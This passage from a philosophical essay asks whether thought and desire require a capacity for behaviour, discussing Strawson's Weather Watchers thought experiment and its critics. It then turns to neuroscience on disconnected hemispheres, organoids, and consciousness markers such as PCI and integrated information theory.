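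A better reply is that Sam's pain state keeps its disposition and the device only masks it. Antony answered that on this view, the temperature of his coffee cup could be pain, since it would also cause planning if connected to the right equipment. Contessa's limit on masks would exclude the cup, but it would also make Sam's pain depend on how the device works. A device that keeps the planning region inactive with a removable drug may be a mask, which would leave Sam in pain, while one that destroys the region would remove the disposition and therefore the pain. In both cases the signal hasn't arrived yet, so it is hard to see why the difference should already matter to Sam.

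Functionalists can also reject Antony's intuition. They often distinguish the core of a mental state, here the activity in the pain region, from everything else that activity needs to play its role. On their view the planning region, even while idle, was part of what made Sam's state pain. Bartlett considers this a stalemate and tries to break it by supposing that Sam is grimacing. The planning region plays no part in the grimace, so disabling that region can't immediately change Sam's face. But if his pain suddenly stopped while he was attending to it, his face would very probably change. Bartlett concludes that the pain continues.

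Bartlett compares Sam to a car whose driver is pressing the brake pedal. Taking off the wheels wouldn't turn off the brake lights. But a functionalist could use this comparison too, because a car without wheels isn't braking, even if its lights are on. Likewise, the activity in Sam's pain region could go on causing the grimace after it had stopped being pain. Bartlett replies that the functionalist then has to predict that many experiences could vanish without the person reacting, and that we have no evidence for this. His reply is persuasive for pain because Sam should be able to notice if he stopped hurting, whereas whether a car counts as braking may be a matter of description.

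Lewis's theory gives the answer Antony wanted, since Sam is still in the state that plays the pain role in other people. But this makes Sam's pain depend on those people, which is at least as strange as making it depend on an idle part of his own brain.

Applying the case to thought takes a further step. Standing beliefs clearly can depend on idle connections. If the device destroyed whatever would lead Joe to remember the beer, look for it or be surprised at its absence, he would no longer believe it was there, even if he was thinking about football at the time. An occurrent thought is more like Sam's pain. Suppose Sam is silently adding 17 and 25 when the device disables everything that would let him say or write the answer. It is hard to believe this would stop him from adding.

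The answer is less clear if the device disables everything Sam knows about numbers. Activity might continue in his brain for a moment, but perhaps nothing would make it a thought about 17 rather than 71. What a person is thinking may well depend on connections he isn't using. But the connections that matter here link the thought to the rest of his knowledge of arithmetic, and they could all remain even if he lost every connection to his muscles.

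## The Weather Watchers

Sam and George both belong to a species whose members move and talk, so neither is a counterexample to the claim that a thinker must at least be of a kind that normally behaves. A counterexample would have to be a whole species that thinks but never behaves. Galen Strawson invented one in *Mental Reality* (1994), and Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker quote his description in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017).

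The Weather Watchers are sentient, intelligent creatures scattered across their planet, each rooted in one place like a tree. They are "profoundly interested in the local weather", though they know they can't change it. They can sense, think and feel, they have beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in an objective, spatial world. But they lack the physiology that behavior requires. Their mental activity has no observable effects, and they are "not even disposed to behave in any way". Strawson also supposes that they can't perform mental acts. Thoughts and images come to them, but they can't set out to think about something.

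Döring and Eker name one of them Wendy, who strongly favors snow and is averse to rain. Suppose clouds are gathering. It occurs to Wendy that it may snow tonight, and she is pleased. Then the air turns warmer and she is disappointed. Someone standing next to her would see no sign of any of this.

Wendy differs from the X-worlders, who would scream if they stopped caring about their families' honor. She also differs from a man with ALS, who once had the nerves needed for movement. No Weather Watcher, including Wendy, ever had such nerves, so Lewis couldn't explain her states by what such states do in the rest of her species.

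Strawson's argument has four steps:

1. The Weather Watchers are conceivable.
2. They have thoughts and desires.
3. They have no disposition to behave.
4. So neither thought nor desire requires a disposition to behave.

### What Strawson was attacking

Strawson argues against what he calls neobehaviorism. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, says its hallmark is treating desires as inseparable from dispositions to overt, public action. Strawson thinks that philosophers who had given up behaviorism often kept this assumption, sometimes without acknowledging it. Functionalists who define desire by the actions it causes are a clear example. Pineda-Oliva (2021) says the default view among philosophers is that desires are roughly dispositions to bring about what one desires, though others have recently challenged it.

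Strawson thinks of the Weather Watchers as physical beings. According to the publisher's summary of *Mental Reality, second edition, with a new appendix* (Random House Books), he defends "naturalized Cartesianism", which combines the view that the mind is entirely physical with the view that conscious experience is fully real. Wendy therefore has something like a brain, and her thoughts are events in it, but the brain has nothing to control.

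One can reject behaviorism without accepting Strawson's alternative. Putnam, who invented the X-worlders, reviewed *Mental Reality* in the London Review of Books and counted it among books he disagreed with "wholly or in large part" but considered genuine contributions to philosophy.

### Thinking about the weather

It is simpler to argue that the Weather Watchers have thoughts than that they have desires. In ‘Mental’, an earlier chapter of his book, Strawson defines a mental being, without reference to behavior, as one that has experiences or is currently capable of having them. When it occurs to Wendy that it may snow, the thought is part of her experience, and it is hard to see why having it would also require a capacity for behavior.

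Wendy's standing beliefs need a different explanation, because she has them even in dreamless sleep. Strawson compares the brain of Louis, a sleeping man who believes that water is wet, to a CD of a Beethoven quartet. The CD makes no music while it sits on the shelf, but it is still a CD of that quartet because of the music that results when someone plays it. Similarly, we can truly say that Louis believes water is wet because of the experiences that result when certain things happen in his brain. Wendy could believe that snow is cold in the same way.

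Strawson admits that he offers an intuition about the importance of experience, not an argument for it. But to accept that Wendy thinks, one only has to agree that a creature with experiences like hers is thinking, not share his view that all thinking creatures have experiences.

A critic could object that Wendy could never have acquired the concepts she needs. The catalogue entry OBNB's *Mental reality* lists sections in Strawson's book on arguments from the conditions for having the concept of space and for having language ability. Perhaps a creature learns what space is only by moving around in it, and learns a language only by talking. This is plausible for human children. But Wendy can see clouds disappear behind a hill and reappear on the other side, which would give her some reason to think that things exist where she can't see them. Even if no creature could learn about space without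 moving, a creature might be born with the concept, as Putnam's super-spartan babies are born knowing the multiplication table.

Critics can also ask what makes Wendy's thought a thought about snow rather than about something else. But most of the debate has been about whether she could want snow.

### Wanting what you can't affect

The theory that conflicts most directly with Strawson's story is the one that Michael Smith defends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) states it roughly as follows:

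*An organism desires p if and only if it is disposed to do whatever it thinks will probably make p the case.*

On this theory, someone who wants a mango must have some tendency to get one, even if she is asleep or unwilling to go to the store. Strawson points out that people want many things they don't think they can influence, such as good weather or a win for their team.

Timothy Schroeder offers a trickier example, in which someone wants a committee to decide in his favor without his doing anything to influence it. Acting to bring this about seems to make no sense. Döring and Eker reply that this person would still be disposed to avoid interfering. If he heard that a well-connected uncle was about to make phone calls on his behalf, he would ask the uncle not to.

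Milligan looks for a desire that comes with no tendency to act. Grief doesn't qualify, because grieving people who want someone back often do things they know are futile. His less serious example is a man whose close friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is really H₂O. The man has no interest in Torter, but he wants his friend to be right, so he wants Torter to be H₂O. He can do nothing to make it true, and he doesn't care enough to do even something futile, such as gaze sadly at the night sky.

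This is a good example of wanting something without being disposed to bring it about. But Milligan points out that the man would still say "I hope you're right", and saying so is behavior. Similarly, football fans can't affect the score, but they still cheer. Everyday examples therefore count against Smith's theory of desire more than against the claim that a creature with desires must be able to show them. To challenge that claim, Strawson needs the Weather Watchers, who can't say what they hope for.

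Strawson also needs a reason to call the Weather Watchers' attitude desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him a pleasure-based theory, on which wanting something to be so means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Wendy meets this condition. Strawson gives two reasons for the theory. First, a desire has to be about something, which he thinks requires consciousness, and pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. Second, creatures who could feel but not act would seem to want whatever would please them. The second reason can't help convince anyone who doubts that the Weather Watchers have desires, because it assumes that they do.

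### Would they act if they had bodies?

If someone gave Wendy arms and a snowmaking machine, she would presumably make snow. A neobehaviorist could therefore say that she is already disposed to make snow but has never had the chance.

Strawson answers by limiting what can trigger a disposition. In Milligan's wording, the triggering conditions "cannot include the transformation of that thing into an agent". Without a limit like this, far too many things would have dispositions to act. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if someone first arranged them into a man like him, but the pile isn't disposed to applaud.

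The neobehaviorist can object that Wendy is very different from a pile of chemicals. Suppose another Weather Watcher, Walter, hates snow. If both of them got arms and a machine, Wendy would switch hers on and Walter would leave his alone. Something about them now explains this difference, whereas nothing about the pile explains why it would become a man who likes Wagner. This is true, but it doesn't follow that Wendy is disposed to switch on machines. A blueprint isn't disposed to keep out the rain, even though the blueprints for two houses may differ in a way that explains why one house would keep out the rain and the other would leak.

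Milligan thinks Strawson's limit is right but not strict enough, because it still allows any change in someone who is already an agent. He adds that the trigger can't include a change in the person's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable, or about which acts would bring about a desired outcome. If it could include the first kind of change, Gandhi would have had a disposition to commit mass murder, since he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable and thought the time was right. Milligan argues that we use dispositions to distinguish people's characters, which we couldn't do if everyone had the dispositions they would have after a change of heart.

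The ban on new beliefs about means is harder to accept. A thirsty man may not know there is a spring behind the next rock. He still seems disposed to drink from any spring he finds, although he would first have to learn it was there. Milligan has to say he is only disposed to become disposed to drink from it. The ban also rules out Smith's theory almost by definition, because Smith explains desire by what people would do given various beliefs about how to get what they want. Strawson doesn't need this part of Milligan's limit for the Weather Watchers. If Wendy came to believe that waving would bring snow, she still wouldn't wave, because she has no arms.

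Strawson also distinguishes having a disposition from being disposed to acquire one. Milligan notes that some commentators consider this a quibble, and cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998). Strawson responded to Smith in the same journal issue with *Replies to Noam Chomsky, Pierre Jacob, Michael Smith, and Paul Snowdon* (1998). Milligan defends the distinction by pointing to its use in ethics. A person with a disposition to kill is corrupt, but one who could acquire such a disposition under bad influences may only be morally weak.

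The distinction matters outside ethics too. An iron nail will pick up pins once someone has magnetized it by stroking it with a magnet, but nobody who needed to pick up pins would call an unmagnetized nail disposed to do it. The objection that this is a quibble is more convincing for a sleeping person, who would answer a question if she were awake. It hardly matters whether we say that she is disposed to answer or that waking her would give her the disposition. Wendy is more like the nail than the sleeper, because she would need nerves and limbs in order to act, whereas waking someone adds no new parts. Contessa's limit on masks therefore also implies that Wendy isn't disposed to act.

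Milligan counts a disposition to try as a disposition to act, and says that paralyzed people are frustrated partly because they have dispositions that don't lead to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia, by contrast, says that some real people with neurological injuries might lack dispositions to act, like Strawson's creatures. If trying is enough, a man with ALS who tries to speak still has a disposition to act even after the nerves have died. Wendy never tries to do anything, so on either view she has no disposition to act.

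### Desires and wishes

Döring and Eker disagree with Strawson on two points. They think the Weather Watchers have dispositions to act, and that they don't have desires.

They hold that anyone who desires something is disposed to do whatever she takes to be conducive to it, where doing something can include a mental act. Since Wendy can't act in any way, they ask whether she could have a disposition that could never show itself. They compare two statements:

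- If Wendy thought that picturing snow would help to bring it, and if she could make herself picture things, she would picture snow.
- If Wendy thought that picturing rain would help to bring it, and if she could make herself picture things, she would picture rain.

Given what Wendy likes, the statement about snow seems true and the statement about rain false. But it is supposed to be impossible for her to make herself picture anything. On the standard theory, from Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, every "if" statement about an impossible situation is automatically true. Döring and Eker conclude that the standard theory is wrong about such statements. They think a disposition that Wendy has now but can never exercise makes the statement about snow true.

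The two statements seem to differ, but we know which is true only because we already know that Wendy likes snow. A behaviorist who explained her liking for snow by her dispositions would therefore be arguing in a circle. Döring and Eker aren't behaviorists, so this isn't a problem for them. But their statements show only that Wendy's attitudes would guide her if she could act. The same was true when she imagined having arms and a machine, and it didn't show that she was disposed to use them.

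They deny that she has desires because of a second condition. They argue that a person can't desire something if she thinks that nothing she could do would help bring it about. She may be undecided about whether she can help, and she needn't have a particular action in mind. But once she is sure that she can't help, she only wishes for it. On this view, someone can wish that Mozart had lived into his late seventies but can't desire it. The Weather Watchers know that they can't influence the weather, so they have wishes about it rather than desires.

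Döring and Eker infer that nobody can desire what she thinks is already the case, because she could do nothing to help bring it about. A blog post, Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), objects that desires would then vanish and reappear too easily. If a woman who wants God to exist starts to believe that he does, and later loses her faith, it is more natural to say that she wanted it all along. The post compares a desire to a magnetic field, which doesn't go away when someone breaks the compass. It accepts that the Weather Watchers could have desires, but argues that we would never have a reason to attribute any to them, because we use desires to explain what people do. That may be right about our evidence, but Strawson's argument requires only that they could have desires.

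The condition about influence also depends on what the Weather Watchers believe, not on what they can do. Suppose Wendy is superstitious and suspects that picturing snow might help to bring it, although she can't picture things at will. Or suppose she has never considered whether anything she did could affect the weather. In either case, she hasn't ruled out every way of helping, so Döring and Eker's reason for saying that she only wishes for snow wouldn't apply. But she would still be incapable of behavior. Their condition may distinguish desires from wishes well, but it doesn't show that a creature needs a capacity for behavior to have desires.

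It matters even less for thought. If Wendy wishes for snow, she is thinking about snow.

### Weather Watchers who feel nothing

In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley argues that Strawson is right that wanting isn't a disposition to act, but wrong to put feeling in its place. He imagines the Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure as well. They still set standards for the weather and notice when the weather meets them, but they feel nothing either way.

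Roughley argues that action and feeling have the same status. Both usually accompany wanting in human beings, and Strawson warns philosophers not to generalize from our own case. If we can coherently imagine creatures who want things without being moved to act, Roughley sees no reason we can't imagine creatures who want things without feeling anything. Strawson says he has a "sense" that such creatures wouldn't have desires, but Roughley complains that Strawson doesn't explain why.

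Roughley then goes through several ways in which wanting might consist in feeling, and finds counterexamples to each:

- Locke thought that wanting something is feeling uneasy without it. But a woman deciding what to do on the first morning of her holiday doesn't check herself for discomfort.
- Perhaps wanting something is expecting to get pleasure from it. But people want their children to do well after their own deaths, and a man may take cold showers for his health without expecting to enjoy them.
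- Moritz Schlick thought that what matters is pleasure in imagining the thing. But people enjoy imagining things that would horrify them if they happened, and someone may want to go to a concert on a friend's advice without imagining it at all.
- Strawson suggests that a reliable tendency to react with pleasure may be enough. But people would enjoy many foods that they have never heard of, and they don't yet want them.

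Wanting also can't be defined as the pain of not having what one wants, because one has to want something before lacking it can be painful.

These examples show that not every desire has a feeling of its own, but not that a creature with no feelings at all could want something. The man takes cold showers because he wants to be healthy, and presumably he would be pleased to be healthy. Roughley also mentions cleaners who want to empty an office bin but get no pleasure from it. They may still care about their wages. Strawson could allow that some desires are connected with feeling only through other desires.

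Roughley, following Anthony Kenny, proposes that wanting something is an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that...". This is hard to apply to the Disaffected Weather Watchers. Suppose one of them sorts days by whether it snows. If snow doesn't please her and she isn't disposed to do anything about it, it is unclear what makes snow something she wants rather than something she wants to avoid or just keeps track of. Roughley admits that we might not ordinarily call what is left "wanting". In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that many philosophers confuse goals with desires that involve feeling, though the two are quite different. Strawson and Roughley may partly be describing different states.

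Schroeder's theory of desire offers one account of what makes snow the thing she wants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he identifies desire with a mechanism for reward-based learning, an unconscious process in which a reward strengthens whatever led to it. In humans, the mechanism is the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. On this view, a creature desires snow if it uses representations of snow to drive this kind of learning. Schroeder thinks the reward system causes pleasure but isn't the same thing as pleasure. There is some evidence for this, since rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes. Carolyn Morillo also bases her theory on the reward system, but she identifies its activity with pleasure.

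Schroeder's theory implies that a creature that can neither move nor feel could have desires, if it could represent things and learn in the right way. If seeing snow strengthened whatever habits of thought a Disaffected Weather Watcher had just been using, and seeing rain didn't, there would be a real difference between what she wanted (snow) and what she merely noticed (rain).

Critics find this outlandish because we learn the word "desire" in connection with action and feeling, not dopamine. Schroeder could answer, as Putnam did about polio, that the word refers to whatever causes the familiar signs, not to the signs themselves. But this reply is weaker for Weather Watchers than for human beings. If whatever drives the Weather Watchers' learning has never caused action or feeling in any of them, it is less clear that it is the same kind of thing as our desires.

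Roughley says the capacity to believe is the one capacity the Weather Watchers can't lose if they are to want anything. A creature can't want it to snow without some idea of what snowing is. Belief doesn't obviously depend on desire in the same way, so a Weather Watcher who wanted nothing might still have thoughts.

### Does imagining them show that they are possible?

Being able to tell a story doesn't prove that it is coherent. Anyone can imagine a mathematician announcing that π is rational, but they are imagining only the announcement, because π could not have been rational. Similarly, when we try to imagine Wendy, we may only be imagining a person who sits very still and looks at the sky but is able to get up.

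Real cases make this worry less serious. The man with the speller went on thinking for months when he could barely move his eyes, if at all, so we don't have to rely entirely on imagination to know that thinking can continue without movement. We do have to imagine a creature that has never moved, and a species of them. But if someone can think without moving, it is hard to see a contradiction in supposing that she has never moved, or that there are others like her. Anyone who thinks there is a contradiction needs to argue why thoughts depend on a history of behavior.

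McGinn (2023), in *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism*, uses a similar method to reach a much stronger conclusion. He says a conscious being might never have moved and have no disposition to move. He then argues that "mental paralysis" is possible too, so a mental state can't be defined by its effects on other mental states either. This makes the method look less reliable, because if Wendy's belief that it is snowing didn't affect what she expected, felt or concluded, it would be hard to say why it was a belief about snow. Strawson doesn't take this step. Wendy is pleased when she thinks it will snow and disappointed when it doesn't, so her thoughts have many effects within her mind.

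The story could also be coherent but describe something that would never happen. In *‘Mental’*, Strawson reports the view that systems for controlling behavior first arose because certain tendencies to move helped creatures survive. Intelligence would be unlikely to evolve in creatures that can't use it. This is a good reason not to expect Weather Watchers on any planet, but it doesn't show that the idea is incoherent.

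Most of Strawson's critics also don't dispute that the story is conceivable. Döring and Eker are willing to imagine Wendy watching the sky and favoring snow. But they think "desire" is the wrong word for her attitude and that she does have some dispositions, and imagining her more vividly won't settle either question.

### Can Wendy direct her attention?

People can do things in their heads, such as deciding to work out a sum, turning their attention from one cloud to another, or keeping up the effort to remember a name. If Wendy could do this, she would have some agency, even though nobody could observe it. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Mental Reality*, Strawson thinks it is a mistake to assume that all behavior is publicly observable. On that view, some mental acts could count as behavior, so he has a good reason to suppose that the Weather Watchers can't perform any.

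The supposition also blocks a defense that relies on connecting Wendy to a scanner. Her thoughts are physical events, so visitors with good enough equipment could detect them, but if the thoughts simply come and go, she couldn't use the equipment to tell the visitors anything. If she could picture snow whenever she chose, she could learn to answer questions as Monti's patient did by imagining tennis, and the defender could say that she had a capacity for behavior and lacked only a machine.

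It is less clear how well a completely passive creature could think. Working out a sum usually involves keeping the problem in mind and checking the steps. Still, more of our thinking is passive than we might expect. Strawson describes being stuck on a problem, going on holiday without thinking about it, and finding when he returns that he can see the answer. He also says he writes sentences by waiting for the words to come to him, and he doesn't think this makes his thoughts any less his own. Wendy might reason similarly. She sees the clouds, remembers that the last clouds like these brought snow, and finds herself expecting snow.

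But when Strawson goes on holiday, he has already worked on the problem, and he can check the answer when it comes. Wendy could do neither on purpose. Perhaps her mind would check its answers automatically, and a doubt would occur to her whenever she made a mistake. She would then be a good thinker who was never in control of her thinking. This is strange but not obviously incoherent, and it is close to what happens in many ordinary dreams.

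If Wendy can instead direct her attention, it is easier to believe that she is intelligent, but Strawson's answer to the neobehaviorist is weaker. Under his limit, a trigger can't turn something into an agent. But if Wendy can already act in her own mind, she is an agent of a sort, and arms would only make her a more capable one. Strawson would then need another reason to say that she isn't disposed to use them. He could use Contessa's limit, because arms and the nerves to move them would be new parts of her. And if behavior means overt movement, speech or output, she would still be a thinker with no capacity for behavior, because turning her attention to another cloud is none of these.

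## Brain tissue with no input or output

The Weather Watchers are imaginary, but surgeons and biologists have produced living brain tissue that can't move anything. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) ask whether such tissue could be conscious. They define an island of awareness as a conscious stream or system that gets no sensory input from the world or the body and can't express anything through movement. Wendy and a patient who imagines tennis on command are both less isolated than this, because she sees the clouds and he hears the command.

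Bayne and colleagues discuss three candidates:

- half of a person's brain, after surgeons have disconnected it to stop seizures
- a whole brain that a machine keeps alive outside the body
- a cerebral organoid, a small structure that grows from stem cells in a laboratory and resembles parts of a developing brain

Some people have come close to this degree of isolation and recovered. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, inflammation of the nerves outside the brain can paralyze every muscle, including those of the eyes, and block much of a person's sensation. Doctors can mistake the condition for brain death, although scans show a normal brain. Some patients later remember being vividly conscious while completely paralyzed. These cases make islands of awareness more plausible, but the patients had intact brains and eventually regained the ability to report, which an island never would.

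### A disconnected hemisphere

When drugs can't control a child's epilepsy and the seizures start in one badly damaged half of the brain, surgeons may perform a hemispherotomy. They cut that half's connections to the other half and to the thalamus and brainstem, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. This is more drastic than split-brain surgery, which separates the two halves but leaves both connected to the body. After a hemispherotomy, the child is awake and can usually talk about how they feel using the half that is still connected, but nobody can question the disconnected half.

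In 2020 Bayne and two colleagues wondered whether the isolated hemisphere falls into a permanent deep sleep. All three were among the researchers who later tested this in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025). They analyzed EEG recordings from ten awake children, made before surgery and again 7 to 35 months after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three.

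The main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how the strength of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. If *P(f)* is the power at frequency *f*, then roughly

*log P(f) = a + b log f*

where *b*, the slope of the line, is the spectral exponent. It is negative, and it becomes more negative when slow waves make up more of the activity. This happens in deep sleep and under most anesthetics. The measure also gives sensible results for people who are conscious but cut off, such as those dreaming under ketamine and those with locked-in syndrome.

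Colombo and colleagues compared the ten patients with 44 healthy children who fell asleep during a daytime recording. Non-REM sleep ranges from stage N1, the lightest, to stage N3, the deepest.

| Part of the patient's brain | Closest state in healthy children |
|---|---|
| Connected side, before and after surgery | Awake |
| Diseased side, before surgery | Between awake and N1 |
| Same side, after surgery | Between N2 and N3 |

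The exponent on the isolated side fell in all ten patients, and in nine it fell below that of every awake healthy child. Disease had already slowed activity on this side a little before the operation, but that alone can't explain such a large change afterward. The cause is probably the loss of signals from the thalamus and brainstem, because the connected side had also lost its links to the other side and showed no such change.

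The isolated cortex wasn't in ordinary sleep either. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeper's, and it produced no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus. When people wake from non-REM sleep and report having experienced nothing, their slow waves tend to have been small and shallow, with no burst of fast activity afterward.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that the recordings are consistent with absent or reduced awareness, but they don't conclude that the isolated side is unconscious. People woken from N3 sleep report no experience only about 70 percent of the time, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small region with more wakeful activity. The usable recordings lasted between about 4 and 13 minutes, so they provide little evidence about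 whether the isolated side changes state over a day.

Brain scans have produced more ambiguous results. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 people after hemispherotomy, eight of whom had enough intact tissue on the isolated side to analyze. The study looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together when people remember or daydream. Activity in these regions still rose and fell together, much as it does in healthy people. But the usual opposition between this network and other areas, in which one becomes less active as the other becomes more active, was weaker.

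Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can persist in coma and deep sleep, and that it can break down during psychedelic experiences that people describe as vivid, which calls even its necessity into question. The EEG results are therefore better evidence about the isolated side than the scans are, and they make it more likely that nothing there counts as thought.

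If the isolated side were thinking, it would lack the relevant capacity for behavior. It would need new nerve fibers before it could move anything, so on Contessa's condition the surgery removed its dispositions rather than masking them. But it isn't clear that the isolated side would be a thinker in its own right. Bayne and colleagues ask whether it would be a second subject or the patient would be one subject with two streams of awareness. The case is a counterexample to the capacity claim only if there are two subjects. If there is only one, that subject can walk and talk, and the case would show only that some of a person's thoughts can be impossible to express.

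### Brains outside bodies

A whole brain outside a body would raise no such doubt about who was thinking. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and connected them to a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients. The system restored circulation and many cell functions for several hours, and some synapses, the junctions between neurons, were spontaneously active. The researchers found no coordinated activity across the brain. But the fluid contained a drug that suppresses neural activity, so the experiment can't show whether a brain in this condition could become conscious without the drug.

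A whole brain may also be a better candidate than a hemisphere because it includes the thalamus and brainstem. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two ways these structures could matter. They may only trigger consciousness, as lightning can start a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. In that case, electrical stimulation might replace them and wake an isolated hemisphere. Or they may be part of what consciousness consists of, in which case a hemisphere without them could never be an island of awareness, but a whole brain still could.

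### Tissue that has never had a body

Unlike a pig's brain or a child's hemisphere, an organoid has never been part of an animal. *'Consciousnessoids'* (Lavazza, 2021) reviews recordings from organoids. The organoids' neurons fire, some respond to light, and after ten months their electrical activity resembles the EEG of some premature babies. Some organoids have lived for years (Cottier, *'Mini brains' kept alive for years appear to age like real brains*).

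None of this is good evidence of awareness. A retina responds to light too, and an organoid's waves could resemble a baby's without the organoid having the rest of a baby's brain activity. According to The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, a panel of experts agreed unanimously that organoids aren't conscious, relying on definitions that involve forming and keeping memories. The conclusion is very probably right, but the definitions are a poor reason for it, since a person with severe amnesia is conscious. In November 2026 the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a framework for testing experimentally whether organoids are conscious. Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, quotes Melloni as saying that she doesn't think they are conscious now but that they conceivably could be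 in the future.

Researchers can also give lab-grown neurons something to control. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Some electrodes stimulated the cells according to the ball's position, and the cells' activity at other electrodes moved the paddle. The cells received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Rallies became longer within about five minutes, but not in cultures that received no feedback.

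Moving the paddle is output, so these cultures behaved, and their behavior improved. Kagan and colleagues called the cultures sentient, meaning that the cells adapted to what they sensed, not that they felt anything. A thermostat that adjusts its own settings also adapts. Newer work has the same limitation. A Frontiers news report (2026) describes "mini brain organoids 'reading' Braille" in an encoding task. Three organoids together did better than one, for reasons the scientists don't yet understand. In the New York Times, Zimmer (2025) quotes the Stanford neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca on companies that want to build computers from organoids: "The P.R. has gone way ahead of what's been done."

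Organoids can also acquire a body. Lavazza mentions some that connected to a spinal cord and made a muscle contract. The contraction isn't a sign of thought, since a frog's leg can also twitch when someone applies a current. *Mäuse mit Großhirn aus menschlichen Stammzellen* (Knoblich, Helmstaedter and Schäfer, 2026) discusses a 2026 experiment in which Stanford researchers placed human organoids in mice that lacked part of the cortex, and the tissue grew to fill most of the gap. These experiments show that lab-grown tissue can gain an output, but not whether it was thinking before it had one.

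### Markers that depend on reports

To find an island of awareness, researchers would have to rely on measurements of the tissue itself. The leading candidate is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). A magnetic pulse disturbs the cortex, EEG records how the disturbance spreads, and a computer calculates how far it can compress the recording. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (Boly, 2026) explains that in people who are awake or dreaming, the response is widespread, long-lasting and varied, which makes it hard to compress. In dreamless sleep it is brief, local and stereotyped. Bauer et al. and Colombo et al. both suggest measuring PCI in isolated hemispheres, though a pulse might set off a seizure.

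Suppose someone did this and the score was high. The reasoning from the score to awareness would be as follows:

1. In people who can report, at the time or later, a high score goes with awareness and a low score goes with its absence.
2. The isolated tissue has a high score.
3. What the score indicates in people who can report, it also indicates in tissue that can never report.
4. So the isolated tissue is aware.

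Anyone who thinks that awareness requires some capacity to show it will reject the third step, because on their view complex activity produces awareness only in a creature that could express it. Citing PCI against this view assumes that it is false. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen reply to Bayne and colleagues that researchers validated such measures by comparing them with ordinary signs of consciousness, which an island can't give. As their title suggests, a high score might indicate only that the cortex is complex.

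A low score has the same weakness. The slow waves in Colombo's patients are evidence against awareness only if they indicate the same thing in an isolated hemisphere as in a sleeping person. The risk of error in both directions is greater with organoids, because an organoid might produce brain-like activity without awareness, or be aware through activity unlike anything in a human brain.

Bayne and colleagues recognize the problem and compare it to the invention of the thermometer. At first, people could check thermometers only against their own sense of warmth, but they eventually trusted the instruments at temperatures nobody could feel. Measures of consciousness have similarly begun to go beyond immediate report, since PCI is high in dreamers who can't respond until they wake up. The comparison is helpful, but people came to trust thermometers partly because different kinds agreed with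 each other. In isolated hemispheres, by contrast, EEG suggests deep sleep while scans show a network that some researchers associate with daydreaming.

The evidence from people who can report may have another problem. According to research described by Neuroscience News, standard experiments don't separate awareness from general information processing. For example, flashing a picture too briefly for someone to see it also reduces how much the brain processes it. A marker of awareness that researchers chose using such experiments might track this processing instead.

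The third step is still reasonable for a hemisphere. If its activity after surgery were just like its activity when the child was awake, it would be odd to say that cutting its outgoing fibers had ended all awareness. Similarly, disabling a connection Sam wasn't using didn't seem able to stop his pain. But this reasoning relies on an intuition about what matters for consciousness, which PCI can't confirm.

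### Why one theory ignores behavior

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory would justify the third step if it were true. It identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself. Φ (phi) is the amount of this power, roughly how much the whole system affects itself beyond what its parts would do if the system were cut at its weakest point.

If two units, A and B, affect each other, cutting the influence in either direction makes a difference, so Φ is greater than zero. If A affects B but B doesn't affect A, a cut that blocks influence from B to A changes nothing, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any network, however large, in which signals only travel forward.

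This calculation excludes output, because output is an effect on something outside the system. Cutting the nerves to the muscles leaves Φ unchanged as long as activity inside the brain stays the same. A network whose signals only travel forward could produce the same output as one with loops, yet the theory implies that only the one with loops could be conscious. Behavior is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness on this theory.

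Integrated information theory doesn't imply that the isolated hemispheres are conscious, because their neurons repeatedly fall silent during slow waves, which interrupts the back-and-forth activity the theory requires. Bayne and colleagues say the theory predicts that isolated pieces of brain tissue will be conscious to different degrees, depending on Φ, its measure of integrated information.

Other theories make different predictions. According to global workspace theory, a stimulus or idea becomes conscious when activity suddenly spreads through a network that includes frontal and parietal areas. The theory allows for islands, but probably not in the three children whose isolated region included no frontal cortex. Some philosophers hold that consciousness extends into the body and its surroundings, a view that rules out islands.

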